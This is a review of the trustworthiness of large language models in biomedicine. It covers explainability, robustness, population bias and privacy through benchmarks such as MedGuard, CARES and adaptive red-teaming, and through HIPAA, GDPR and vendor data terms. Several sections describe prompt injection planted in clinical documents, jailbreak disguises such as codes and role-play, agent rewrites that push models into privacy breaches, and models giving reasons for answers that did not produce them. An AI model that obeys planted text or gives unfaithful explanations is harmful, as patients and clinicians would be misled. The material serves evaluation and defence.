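# Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Biomedicine: Explainability, Adversarial Robustness, Population Bias and Data Privacy

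## How language models are used in biomedicine and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then adapted to answer questions and follow instructions. In biomedicine, doctors use LLMs to draft notes and look up evidence, patients use them to make sense of symptoms and test results, and researchers use them to extract facts from articles. Related models use coded health records instead of prose to predict what will happen to a patient next. Any of these systems can give a wrong answer. They can also fail in ways that a count of right and wrong answers can miss. They can expose a patient's data, change an answer because the input was reworded, serve one group of patients worse than another, or justify an answer with a reason that played no part in producing it.

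AI use in health care is already common in the United States. In early 2026, 72% of the doctors who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from published research, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

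### What people use the models for

Hospitals have adopted language models most widely for paperwork. In one survey, 68% of health systems had adopted AI note-taking (Fierce Healthcare, *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*). Many of these tools listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Other tools write discharge summaries, which give the next doctor the patient's hospital history. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, to write Dutch summaries for 292 patients inside a hospital's own record system. Two clinicians from a pool of eight scored each summary from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing whether the model or a physician had written it.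 The median total was 14 out of 15 for both, though the model's summaries were more concise and left more out. Despite the equal medians, both reviewers said they would trust the summary in routine care for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's.

Diagnosis is a rarer use (17% of the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey) and a riskier one. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on real emergency patients at Beth Israel in Boston. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model and two experienced physicians worked from the same electronic records at three points between triage and admission. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that in the early cases the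 model named the right diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, against about 50% to 55% for the physicians. This is a strong result for reading charts, but the model and the physicians were giving second opinions without examining the patient.

Patients mostly use chatbots on their own, without a hospital's checks. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of US adults use them to work out what is causing a symptom, and that a similar share use them for tasks such as understanding a lab result. Among these users, 29% are very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and 26% are not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

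Summarising research and standards of care is now the most common use among respondents to the American Medical Association's survey, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Models also extract specific details from papers, such as the drug, the dose, the number of patients and each side effect in a cancer drug trial, and enter them in a table.

Forecasting from coded records is older than LLMs. The US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for example to score a patient's risk of readmission. Most such scores come from conventional statistical models, each built to answer one question. The newer approach is to train one model on whole patient histories and use it to answer many questions.

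These uses differ in how much harm an error can do. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, rate drafting and literature summaries as low risk, because a clinician can review the text before it reaches the chart or the patient. They rate chart synthesis before a visit as moderate risk, and triage, diagnosis and dosing as the highest risk. They also treat autonomy as a separate source of risk, and consider a system that sends a message to a patient by itself more dangerous than one that drafts the same message for approval.

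### How a model comes to do these things

Developers begin with pretraining. They feed a network a vast body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before it. Meta's LLaMA 3 went through 15 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the data, since the next word in the text is itself the right answer; Ruan, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for bioinformatics*, describe this as self-supervised learning. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the network to lower the sum

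−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. This sum rewards likely continuations, which, as Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, point out, need not be factual ones. It also gives the network a reason to store things. One way to lower the sum for a rare string, such as a name beside an unusual diagnosis, is to retain that exact string. Researchers call this memorisation, and it is the root of much of the privacy problem.

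Continued pretraining extends a model's original pretraining with text from one field. The Me-LLaMA models, for example, are LLaMA models pretrained further on medical text. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples, each of which pairs an input with the output the developer wants, such as a patient's ward notes with the discharge summary a physician wrote from them.

Prompting does not change the network. The user puts instructions into the input, perhaps with a few worked examples. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compares prompting with fine-tuning on German-language notes from a Swiss hospital, using three open models that the hospital could run on its own machines. The smallest model, Mixtral 8×7B, did best overall after fine-tuning, ahead of larger models that were only prompted. The physicians who graded the notes agreed poorly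 with one another, which makes the ranking less certain.

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so that the model can use material newer or more specific than its training data. OpenEvidence uses retrieval. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 prompts and checked all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited papers support the claims attached to them, which is harder to check and matters more to a doctor.

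An electronic health record (EHR) foundation model is also trained to predict the next token, but its tokens are coded events, such as a type 2 diabetes diagnosis, a metformin prescription, a high blood-sugar result, a three-month gap and a clinic visit. Given a patient's history, the model generates a possible continuation. To estimate the patient's risk of a heart attack within five years, an analyst can generate 200 continuations and count how many include a heart attack in that period. If 24 do, the estimated risk is 12%. Such a model cannot chat, and its privacy risk differs from that of a text model, which might reproduce a sentence from a clinic letter. Someone who knows part of a patient's history could enter it into an EHR foundation model and get back the rest.

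### Four properties and one patient

Aljohani, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, take from earlier work by Bi and colleagues four things that trust in biomedical AI depends on: explainability, robustness, fair treatment across populations, and data privacy. They then add truthfulness and safety. Usage varies a good deal. Their own definition of robustness takes in hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) and bias, which makes it hard to tell apart from everything else. Narrower definitions are easier to test:

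- Explainability means that people can find out why a model gave the answer it did. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer, and does not merely sound plausible.
- Robustness means that a correct answer stays correct when the input changes in ways that should not alter it, whether by accident or by someone's design.
- Equal treatment means that a patient's race, sex, age or income affects the answer, or its quality, only where there is a medical reason. (Researchers have several formal definitions of fairness, and these can disagree.)
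- Privacy means that information about a patient reaches only people entitled to it, both when someone sends it to a model and after a model has trained on it.

Suppose a family doctor receives the discharge summary of a 68-year-old Black woman who was in hospital with heart failure. The doctor gives it to a language model and asks which medicines the patient should continue and what follow-up she needs.

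Entering a patient's summary into a language model puts her privacy at risk before the model answers. The summary contains her name, admission dates and diagnoses, and the company that runs the model may keep the text. Health privacy law limits which companies may receive it and on what terms. If a developer later fine-tunes a model on that text, the model may memorise it, and someone who types in the opening lines might get the rest. Deleting her name gives only limited protection, because her age, town and week of admission may be enough to identify her.

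Now suppose the doctor's assistant retypes the medicine list and replaces the hospital's "furosemide" with "Lasix", a brand name for the same drug. If the model then leaves out the blood test it recommended earlier, it is not robust. Prompt injection is a hostile version of this failure. Someone plants a line in the document instructing the model to recommend a particular product, and the model follows it as if the doctor had asked.

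To check for unequal treatment, a tester would submit the summary twice, changing only "Black" to "white" (a counterfactual vignette). If the model recommends a heart specialist only for the white patient, and the difference holds over many such pairs, race is affecting the care it recommends.

A doctor might ask the model why it did not recommend a referral, and the model might answer that the patient's kidney tests are stable. A tester may then find that deleting the kidney tests leaves the recommendation unchanged, while deleting the line about her insurance reverses it. In that case, the stated reason was not the real one, but a doctor who checked it against the chart would have found nothing wrong.

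### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A model could fail this patient in all four ways and still be right for most patients. If a model is tested on 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and is right for 92% of the first group and 72% of the second, its overall accuracy is 90%, which hides the 20-point gap. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the answers would stay the same if the input were reworded, whether the reasons given were the real ones, or what the model has retained about the people in its training data.

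Careful studies of quality can also leave robustness and explanation untested. Mehri and colleagues tested the quality of the summaries well, but did not design their study to test either of these. They generated each summary once, at the setting that minimises random variation, and did not test how the output varied. The software vendor owns the exact prompt and does not disclose it. They did attend closely to privacy, by keeping readable patient data within the hospital's own secure systems.

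Small error rates also need careful interpretation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations, or roughly 84 sentences, serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. These figures do not show whether those 84 sentences were spread evenly across patients.

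Much of the evidence on medical models comes from a few shared datasets. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. OpenAI's HealthBench contains open-ended health conversations, and a grader marks the model's replies against rules that physicians wrote for each case. MIMIC is a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, which researchers use both to train and to test models. For example, *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models check 50 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the latest version, for missing information, and the best models agreed only moderately with clinicians.

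High scores on the exam questions now mean much less. Patil and colleagues note that leading models score near the maximum on licensing-style questions, which may also have been in the training data. According to JMIR, peer reviewers raised a similar objection to a 2026 comparison of medical tools with general models, and the researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) went further in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, basing their evaluation on 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had submitted to OpenEvidence.

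Tests with better questions still measure only how the model performs alone, and a competent doctor using a capable model can do worse than the model by itself. In the randomised studies that Patil and colleagues review, giving physicians access to GPT-4 did not reliably improve their diagnostic reasoning, although a related trial found that it improved their decisions about management.

### Where the properties conflict

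Improving one property can damage another. For example, to find out whether a model serves Black patients worse, a hospital has to know which patients are Black and link that to the model's answers, but race is sensitive information that a privacy officer would like to remove. The Dutch hospital's records included administrative sex but not gender identity, so they could not leak patients' gender identity, but nobody could use them to check whether the summaries treated patients unequally on that basis.

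Differential privacy protects patients by adding random noise during training so that no single patient's record has much influence on the model. Aljohani and colleagues note that this can make the model less accurate. The loss is probably greatest for small groups, because noise strong enough to hide one patient can also hide a pattern that only a few dozen patients share.

Explanations conflict with privacy when the most convincing reason for a forecast is a set of similar past patients, because the doctor would then see their records. Robustness can also conflict with good care. Training a model to give the same answer regardless of a patient's sex will remove some prejudice, but may also teach it to overlook pregnancy as a reason to avoid a drug.

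Some of these conflicts are milder in practice than in theory. For example, a hospital can keep race in a separate file that the model never receives and that only auditors may open. The auditors can then compare outcomes between groups, though the hospital has one more sensitive file to protect.

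## Comparing models with broad safety tests

A hospital choosing between language models can begin with published tests that cover several properties at once. Consulting these tests takes little effort and can rule out a model early, but their scores are easy to misread if the hospital doesn't know how the testers computed them.

Tests this broad are uncommon. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) searched five databases in January 2025 and kept 247 studies out of 25,156 records. Of the 247 studies, 143 measured accuracy, 17 measured robustness, 2 measured privacy and none measured security. The review doesn't cover every evaluation, because it included only original studies with a numerical result that the reviewers could turn into a score. They would have excluded a study that examined privacy without scoring it.

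The reviewers' categories are also loose. They put readability under explainability, and words such as "concise" and "comprehensive" under fairness, so their count of 93 fairness studies is probably too high. An LLM did the sorting, and nobody checked its work against human judgement. Even so, privacy would look well studied only if the true count were many times higher.

### MedGuard: the same questions for every model

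MedGuard is a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each of ten aspects of safety. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, introduced it in a preprint that covered 11 models. The journal version, in *Communications Medicine* (2026), covers 16. GPT-4 drafted questions from handwritten examples, and experts checked every one. The ten aspects belong to five principles:

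- Fairness questions ask for a patient's risk of death, or the cost of treatment, in several versions of a case that differ only in sex, race or ethnicity. Others test whether the model can recognise stigmatising remarks about conditions such as HIV or obesity.
- Privacy questions give identifying details of a patient in MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston hospital database, and ask for more. The only correct choice is to decline.
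- Resilience questions come with a planted instruction, for example to favour one company's drugs, which the model has to ignore.
- Robustness questions are MedQA exam questions in lay language, with typing errors, in Spanish or in Chinese.
- Truthfulness questions ask the model to tell accurate summaries of research from scrambled ones, and to disagree with a confident doctor who is wrong.

Average scores in the preprint ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. GPT-4 scored highest, followed by Meta's Llama-3-70B at 0.67. The two models with extra medical training, Meditron-70B and PMC-LLaMA-13B, scored lowest, so a medical model is not necessarily safer. All 11 models did worse on MedGuard than on ordinary MedQA questions, and UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes the same pattern among the 16 models in the journal version.

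Race equity was the weakest aspect, with the 16 models averaging 0.11 and none scoring above 0.5. To earn a point, a model has to give the same answer for the Asian, Black, Hispanic and white versions of a case, so on average the models gave differing answers in 89% of cases. Fair answers can differ between groups, but a medical expert had confirmed that race and sex were irrelevant to these cases.

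That figure does not show which patients got the higher estimates, or even that race caused the differences. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to any version of a case 80% of the time and otherwise picks another at random, regardless of race or sex. Two versions will agree about 65% of the time, but four only about 41%. Race equity, which needs four matching answers, will then score lower than sex equity, which needs only two, although neither attribute had any effect. A useful control would vary something irrelevant, such as the patient's initials, and count how often the answer changes. The low score is still a good reason for caution, because a risk estimate that shifts this easily is hard to use, whatever the cause.

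The privacy score measures whether a model declines to answer, not what it has memorized. A model that has no information about the patient but guesses "stroke" gets no credit, and both medical models scored zero on this measure. A model could also decline every question and still contain patient records that another prompt would reveal.

Five medical professionals answered a sample of 200 questions, each answered by two of them. They beat the average of the four comparison models, most clearly on fairness and resisting manipulation. In the preprint, those four included Meditron-70B, one of the weakest models tested, which lowered the average. But the professionals also did better than GPT-4 on sex and race equity.

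Yang and colleagues found that safety instructions barely changed the models' scores. The instructions, which the professionals also received, were to comply with medical rules, respect patients and keep patient information from unauthorised people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved Google's Gemini models on fairness, resilience and robustness but made them worse on privacy and truthfulness.

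### CARES: counting needless refusals

A model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing nearly everything, which would make it useless in a clinic. *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalises both harmful answers and needless refusals. It contains over 18,000 prompts at four levels, from harmless to severely harmful. Many are phrased indirectly, written in a word-substitution code or framed as role-play. Some harmless prompts are disguised in these ways too, to test whether models reject legitimate questions because they look odd. A 2024 benchmark for medical image models is also called CARES.

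A model scores 1 on a harmless request if it complies and 0 if it refuses or hedges. On a harmful request, it scores 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. If it replies cautiously to a harmful request without refusing, it scores 1 for mild harm, 0.5 for moderate harm and 0 for severe harm. The model's Safety Score is its average over all prompts.

OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the 26 models, at 0.71, but a program that refused every prompt might have scored higher. If the four levels are equally common, as they were when the researchers first generated the prompts, that program would get no credit for the harmless quarter and full credit for the rest, for a total of 0.75. A buyer therefore needs to know separately how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

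A model's ranking can depend heavily on the test. Meditron-70B was next to last on MedGuard but tied for fourth on CARES, where it scored 0.67, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.61. One possible reason is that a muddled reply can earn credit on CARES if it is mistaken for caution, whereas MedGuard requires a correct choice from a list.

Disguises lowered every model's scores, and indirect questions and role-play lowered them more than codes did. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the type of disguise and add a matching reminder to the prompt. This considerably helped weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Llama models, but made little difference to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

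### Tests that adapt to the model

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used software agents that rewrite a question after seeing how the model answered. They call this dynamic red-teaming, and applied it to 15 models in four areas: robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination. (A sixteenth model, o3-mini, took only the robustness test, and the hallucination test used fixed prompts.)

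The robustness test started with MedQA, on which the models had a median score of 86%. When the instruction was changed from "only one option is correct" to "more than one option can be correct", the median fell to 80%, and three models lost more than 35%. The new instruction makes the exam harder, because a model can no longer stop at the best option and has to judge each one separately. The drop is therefore not good evidence of fragile knowledge.

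Next, the researchers took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let an agent alter them for up to five rounds. The agent could make six kinds of change. It could add irrelevant details, suggest a wrong answer by mentioning, for example, a recent similar case, or add more plausible options. It could also invert the question, so that the model had to pick the inappropriate treatments, or replace the correct option with a statement that none of the options is correct. Finally, it could insert an impossible measurement, such as a body temperature of 48°C, which the model had to flag. After each round, the agent used the model's replies to plan the next change, and it stopped at the first error.

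This procedure overturned 94% of the initially correct answers. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. Proprietary models as a group failed on 87% and open ones on 98%.

"Overturned" is slightly misleading here, because only the first three kinds of change test robustness, if robustness means keeping a correct answer when nothing relevant has changed. Inversion, negation and the impossible measurement each create a new correct answer, so a model that fails has got a different question wrong rather than given up a correct answer to the original. Of the six changes, inversion caused the most failures, at an average rate of 60%, and a model that found only some of the inverted answers got no credit. Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, but only 86% of those with extra options.

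Repeated attempts also inflate the failure rate. If a model has a 40% chance of failing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing at least once in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. On the same assumption, a 94% failure rate over five attempts corresponds to 43% per attempt, and o4-mini's 69% to 21%. Independence is a crude assumption because the agent learned from earlier replies. Most models failed within one to three rounds, so repetition explains only part of the result.

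In the HealthBench experiment, the agent got only one attempt, which avoids this problem. It picked a criterion that the model's first answer had met, such as advising a visit to the emergency department, and rewrote the user's message to make the model miss it. Over 192 cases, the six best models missed the criterion 76% of the time on average, and each missed it more than 70% of the time. This is stronger evidence of fragility than the MedQA result, but ordinary patients would see failures far less often, because the agent chose both the criterion and the rewrite to cause a failure. The experiment also does not help in choosing among the six models, because the differences between them were not statistically significant.

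### What the privacy, bias and hallucination figures measure

Pan and colleagues report failure rates of 86% for privacy and 81% for bias in their abstract, and averages of 91% and 87% later in the article. These figures measure different things.

| Area | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, MedQA | 94% | Questions first answered correctly, then failed in altered form within five rounds |
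| Robustness, HealthBench | 76% | Criteria first met, then missed after one rewrite (six best models) |
| Privacy | 86% | Plain requests that led to a breach (15 models) |
| Privacy | 67% | The same requests, with a reminder to obey privacy law |
| Privacy | 91% | Requests that led to a breach after disguises (10 models) |
| Bias | 81% | Decisions that changed after one sentence invoking a cognitive bias |
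| Bias | 24% | Decisions that changed with the patient's identity |
| Bias | 87% | Decisions that changed under at least one of four kinds of pressure |
| Hallucination | 74% | Answers with a factual or reasoning error, on prompts that had defeated older models |

The privacy test consists of 81 requests that would break US or European privacy rules if the model carried them out, for instance by oversharing in a message or posting a patient's details on social media. It does not test what a model has memorised. The requests behind the 86% rate used no trickery, although each told the model to output only the text, without comment. Removing that instruction lowered the rate only to 84%.

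A reminder that named the US and European privacy laws cut the rate to 67%. This was a much larger improvement than MedGuard's general safety instructions produced, perhaps because the reminder was more specific. The researchers then disguised the request for the ten models whose rates had fallen below 80% with the reminder. They added kind motives or unrelated instructions, made the request vaguer, or included a token reminder about confidentiality. The token reminder worked best, possibly because it suggested that someone had already dealt with privacy. With all the disguises combined, the average rate reached 91%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 73%, while DeepSeek-R1 and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B failed every time. The 91% excludes the five models that did worst with the privacy-law reminder, so the difference between it and 86% does not measure the effect of the disguises.

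The 81% for bias is the share of cases in which the model's choice changed after the agent added one sentence to the clinical note, suggesting for example that a senior colleague preferred a certain treatment. The abstract calls these "fairness tests", which is easy to misread because the added sentences did not concern the patient's race or income. When the agent instead changed the patient's identity, using labels such as "Black patient" or "unhoused patient", the choice changed in 24% of cases. Changes in the patient's emotional tone or way of speaking had about the same effect. The 24% is more relevant to discrimination, although the agent picked the label it predicted was most likely to change the answer.

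The 87% is the share of cases in which at least one of the four kinds of pressure changed the decision. If the four had acted independently, the combined rate would have been about 92%, so cases vulnerable to one kind tended to be vulnerable to others. A changed decision is not always an error. The 415 cases deliberately gave limited detail, and some left room for judgement. A doctor might reasonably change a decision after hearing that a treatment had recently gone badly for similar patients.

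To test for hallucination, the researchers used 131 prompts that had already produced errors from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without adapting them to each model. LLM-based checkers looked for seven kinds of fault, including false facts, invented citations and unsafe advice. They found errors in 62.6% of answers from proprietary models and 72.5% from open ones, which averages to about 67% over the 15 models. The 74% in the abstract is probably the rate after a statistical correction for the checkers' mistakes, since the checkers had judged only 82% of known cases correctly. Because the prompts were chosen to be difficult, neither figure describes everyday use.

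### Average scores and worst cases

Pan and colleagues have a serious case for testing models this hard. In real conversations, unlike fixed exam questions, patients leave things out, add irrelevant worries and correct themselves later, and clinicians revise decisions as new findings arrive. Published questions can also end up in training data, and a test that generates new ones on each run is harder to memorise. Because one model may serve thousands of patients, a rare fault can harm many of them.

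*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument from 690 medical scenarios and 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.887 and never scored below 0.53. A buyer's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether they compared average or minimum scores.

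Neither choice follows from the numbers alone. A minimum can rest on a single answer, and one complete failure in 690 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 1 in 125 or as low as 1 in many thousands. The choice depends on which scenario failed and whether the failure recurs when someone repeats the test. There is also some doubt about the scoring, because GPT-5 first assessed every answer, including its own, and people reviewed 10% of the total. They found that it gave too much credit to sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step. All the authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI.

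The right statistic depends on how the model will be used. If clinicians will check every draft, the average indicates roughly how much they will have to correct. If the model sends messages without review, the rate of serious failures matters more. At a rate of 1 in 690, a service that sends 10,000 messages a month would produce about 14 serious failures. The success rate of an adaptive attack is most relevant to a public chatbot, where a hostile user can try repeatedly. It is much less relevant to a summarising tool that only hospital staff can reach, although hidden instructions in a document could still affect it.

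### Using the results to choose a model

Most of these results are for models that developers have since replaced. MedGuard's preprint tested models from the generation of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. UVA Research News describes the 16 models in MedGuard's journal version only by type. The newest models in CARES are from spring 2025, and Pan and colleagues tested versions dated from August 2024 to June 2025. Feier and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

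Most evidence on models from 2026 is about capability. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares Fable 5 with two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, under identical conditions. Medical capability does not show whether these models would resist the pressures in the MedGuard, CARES or red-teaming tests, or whether they would fail as often as models from 2025 did.

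Stronger models can also expose mistakes in the tests. The Fable 5 paper cites Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. The audit found more than twenty errors in the benchmark's calculators. GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 95% to 97% once it received the calculator's specification, and the remaining errors came from faulty answer keys.

Some of these tests are cheap to repeat. Pan and colleagues put the cost per model at $8 to $12 for robustness, $10 for bias, $5 for privacy and $10 to $15 for hallucination, or about $33 to $42 for all four. They have also released their privacy and bias questions. A hospital can therefore test the exact model version it plans to use, with its own instructions and retrieval system, and have a clinician read the failures, though staff time will cost far more than the computing.

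The hospital should compare models on the parts of the test that match how it will use them. For a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients, MedGuard's Spanish score matters more than its overall average. But each aspect has only 100 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, and a gap of three or four points between two models may be due to chance. Looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong is a more sensitive comparison, and gives the clinicians a short list of answers to read.

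## Protecting patient data sent to a model

After choosing a model, a hospital has to decide where to run it and how much of each patient's record to send it. Those two decisions largely determine who else can read the record.

### The path of a note

Suppose the doctor treating the 68-year-old woman with heart failure copies her discharge summary from the record system into a model and asks which medicines she should continue. The prompt is the first place her data is exposed, and prompts often contain more than the question requires. Answering this question requires her drug list, diagnoses and kidney results, but not her address or her daughter's phone number. Software that builds prompts automatically can make this worse by attaching the whole chart.

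The company running the model may then store a copy. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies sent through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them.

The company may also train later models on the text, and those models might memorise parts of it. According to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

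Connected tools pass the data to further recipients. If the model searches the web for her diagnosis, her drugs and the name of her town, the search company receives part of her record. OpenAI warns API customers that outside tool servers keep data under their own policies. The number of such connections is growing: in November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced agents that work across other healthcare software. (An attacker can also use a connected tool to extract data, by hiding instructions in a document.)

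Finally, the model's reply repeats details from the summary. The reply stays in the chat history and may be saved to a "memory" that affects later chats. Someone can also paste it into the wrong patient's chart.

AI note-taking tools collect patient data earlier, when they record the consultation. Patil and colleagues note that consent practices vary and that patients may misunderstand whether the tool stores or reuses what they said.

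### What the law requires

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health plans, claims clearinghouses and most providers, which it calls covered entities. It also binds their business associates, the companies that handle protected health information (PHI) for them. A hospital may have an AI company process PHI on its behalf only under a business associate agreement (BAA). This contract limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. As OpenAI tells customers, signing a BAA does not by itself make an application compliant. The hospital must still assess its own security risks and, for most purposes other than treatment, share only the minimum necessary PHI.

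HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, and it offers two routes to de-identification:

- Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, record numbers, phone numbers, dates more specific than a year, ages over 89 and most places smaller than a state. The last is a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.
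- Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical training finds that the risk of identification is very small, and documents why.

Safe Harbor is easier to check. Expert determination costs more but can preserve details that Safe Harbor removes, such as the dates needed to study how soon a side effect appears after a patient takes a drug.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley et al., 2026) argues that the catch-all covers even a hospital's own shorthand, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. The shorthand can reveal the facility, which may be enough to identify a child when combined with a rare diagnosis and a service date.

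The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds it. It prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or care by professionals bound to confidentiality. A hospital that uses an outside model needs a legal basis, a contract under which the provider acts only on the hospital's instructions, and safeguards for data that leaves the European Economic Area. Large-scale use of health data also requires a written impact assessment.

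GDPR has no equivalent of the Safe Harbor list. Data is anonymous only if the person cannot be identified by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. Replacing names with codes does not meet that test while the hospital keeps the key. A note that passes Safe Harbor could therefore still count as personal data under GDPR.

### Records that patients give to a chatbot

HIPAA's protection depends on who holds a record. If a patient downloads her medical summary from the hospital's portal and gives it to a consumer chatbot, the chatbot company is usually neither a covered entity nor working for one, so HIPAA does not apply to its copy. Some state laws may still protect her, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its users. Beyond that, she depends on the company's terms, which it can change.

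OpenAI changed its training promise for ChatGPT's health feature within months. The feature lets US users connect hospital records and data from Apple Health or its Android counterpart. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not for covered entities and comes without a BAA. When OpenAI introduced an early version in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in a separate health space, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) extended the promise to all conversations that use connected records, "regardless of the model-training setting".

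That promise no longer holds. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, still excludes the synced records from training, but OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, depending on whether the user has "Improve the model for everyone" turned on. This setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. In December, *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) alerted clinicians to the reversal.

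The remaining distinction between records and conversations gives a patient little protection. If the woman asks ChatGPT to explain her potassium result, OpenAI will not train on the synced lab record, but it may train on a reply that quotes and interprets the result. OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training data but does not give an error rate.

Turning the setting off protects only new conversations. Even then, if a user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects a hospital account, but details already in the chat history remain until the user deletes the chats.

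OpenAI also changed the default permission for using connected records. In July, ChatGPT asked before using them. Health now follows the user's general setting for plugins, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions". Authorised staff can read consumer chats for purposes such as support and legal matters. OpenAI advises users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed, even though Health is designed to take in medical records.

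Other companies' terms differ. Anthropic, for example, lists improving its services among its uses of consumer health data, but only "in an aggregated form".

### Contracts and local machines

A hospital can avoid most of these problems by using a HIPAA-eligible hosted service under a BAA. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and suitably configured versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. ChatGPT Business is not eligible, but a small practice could easily assume that HIPAA allows it to use the plan with patient data, because the plan is paid and OpenAI does not train on its content by default.

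The BAA also excludes some features of covered products. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, these include "improved memory", which draws on past chats, and tasks triggered by activity in a connected app. OpenAI turns both off by default, but an administrator can enable them. For API customers, the BAA excludes live web search but can cover searches of stored copies of pages if the customer has zero data retention.

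Zero data retention, which requires OpenAI's approval, keeps prompts and replies out of the monitoring logs. OpenAI may withdraw it for particular models after notifying the customer, and may keep flagged content to investigate severe risks. Some features store data even with zero retention enabled.

Choosing a region does not necessarily keep the data there. OpenAI offers both storage and processing in the United States and Europe, but only storage in the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, so it may process a British hospital's notes abroad. For newer models, regional hosting adds 10% to the price.

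Microsoft sells models from several developers through its cloud. According to replies on Microsoft Q&A (2026), a support forum, Microsoft's standard business contracts already include a business associate agreement (BAA), and customers with a managed account can have the default 30-day data retention reduced to zero.

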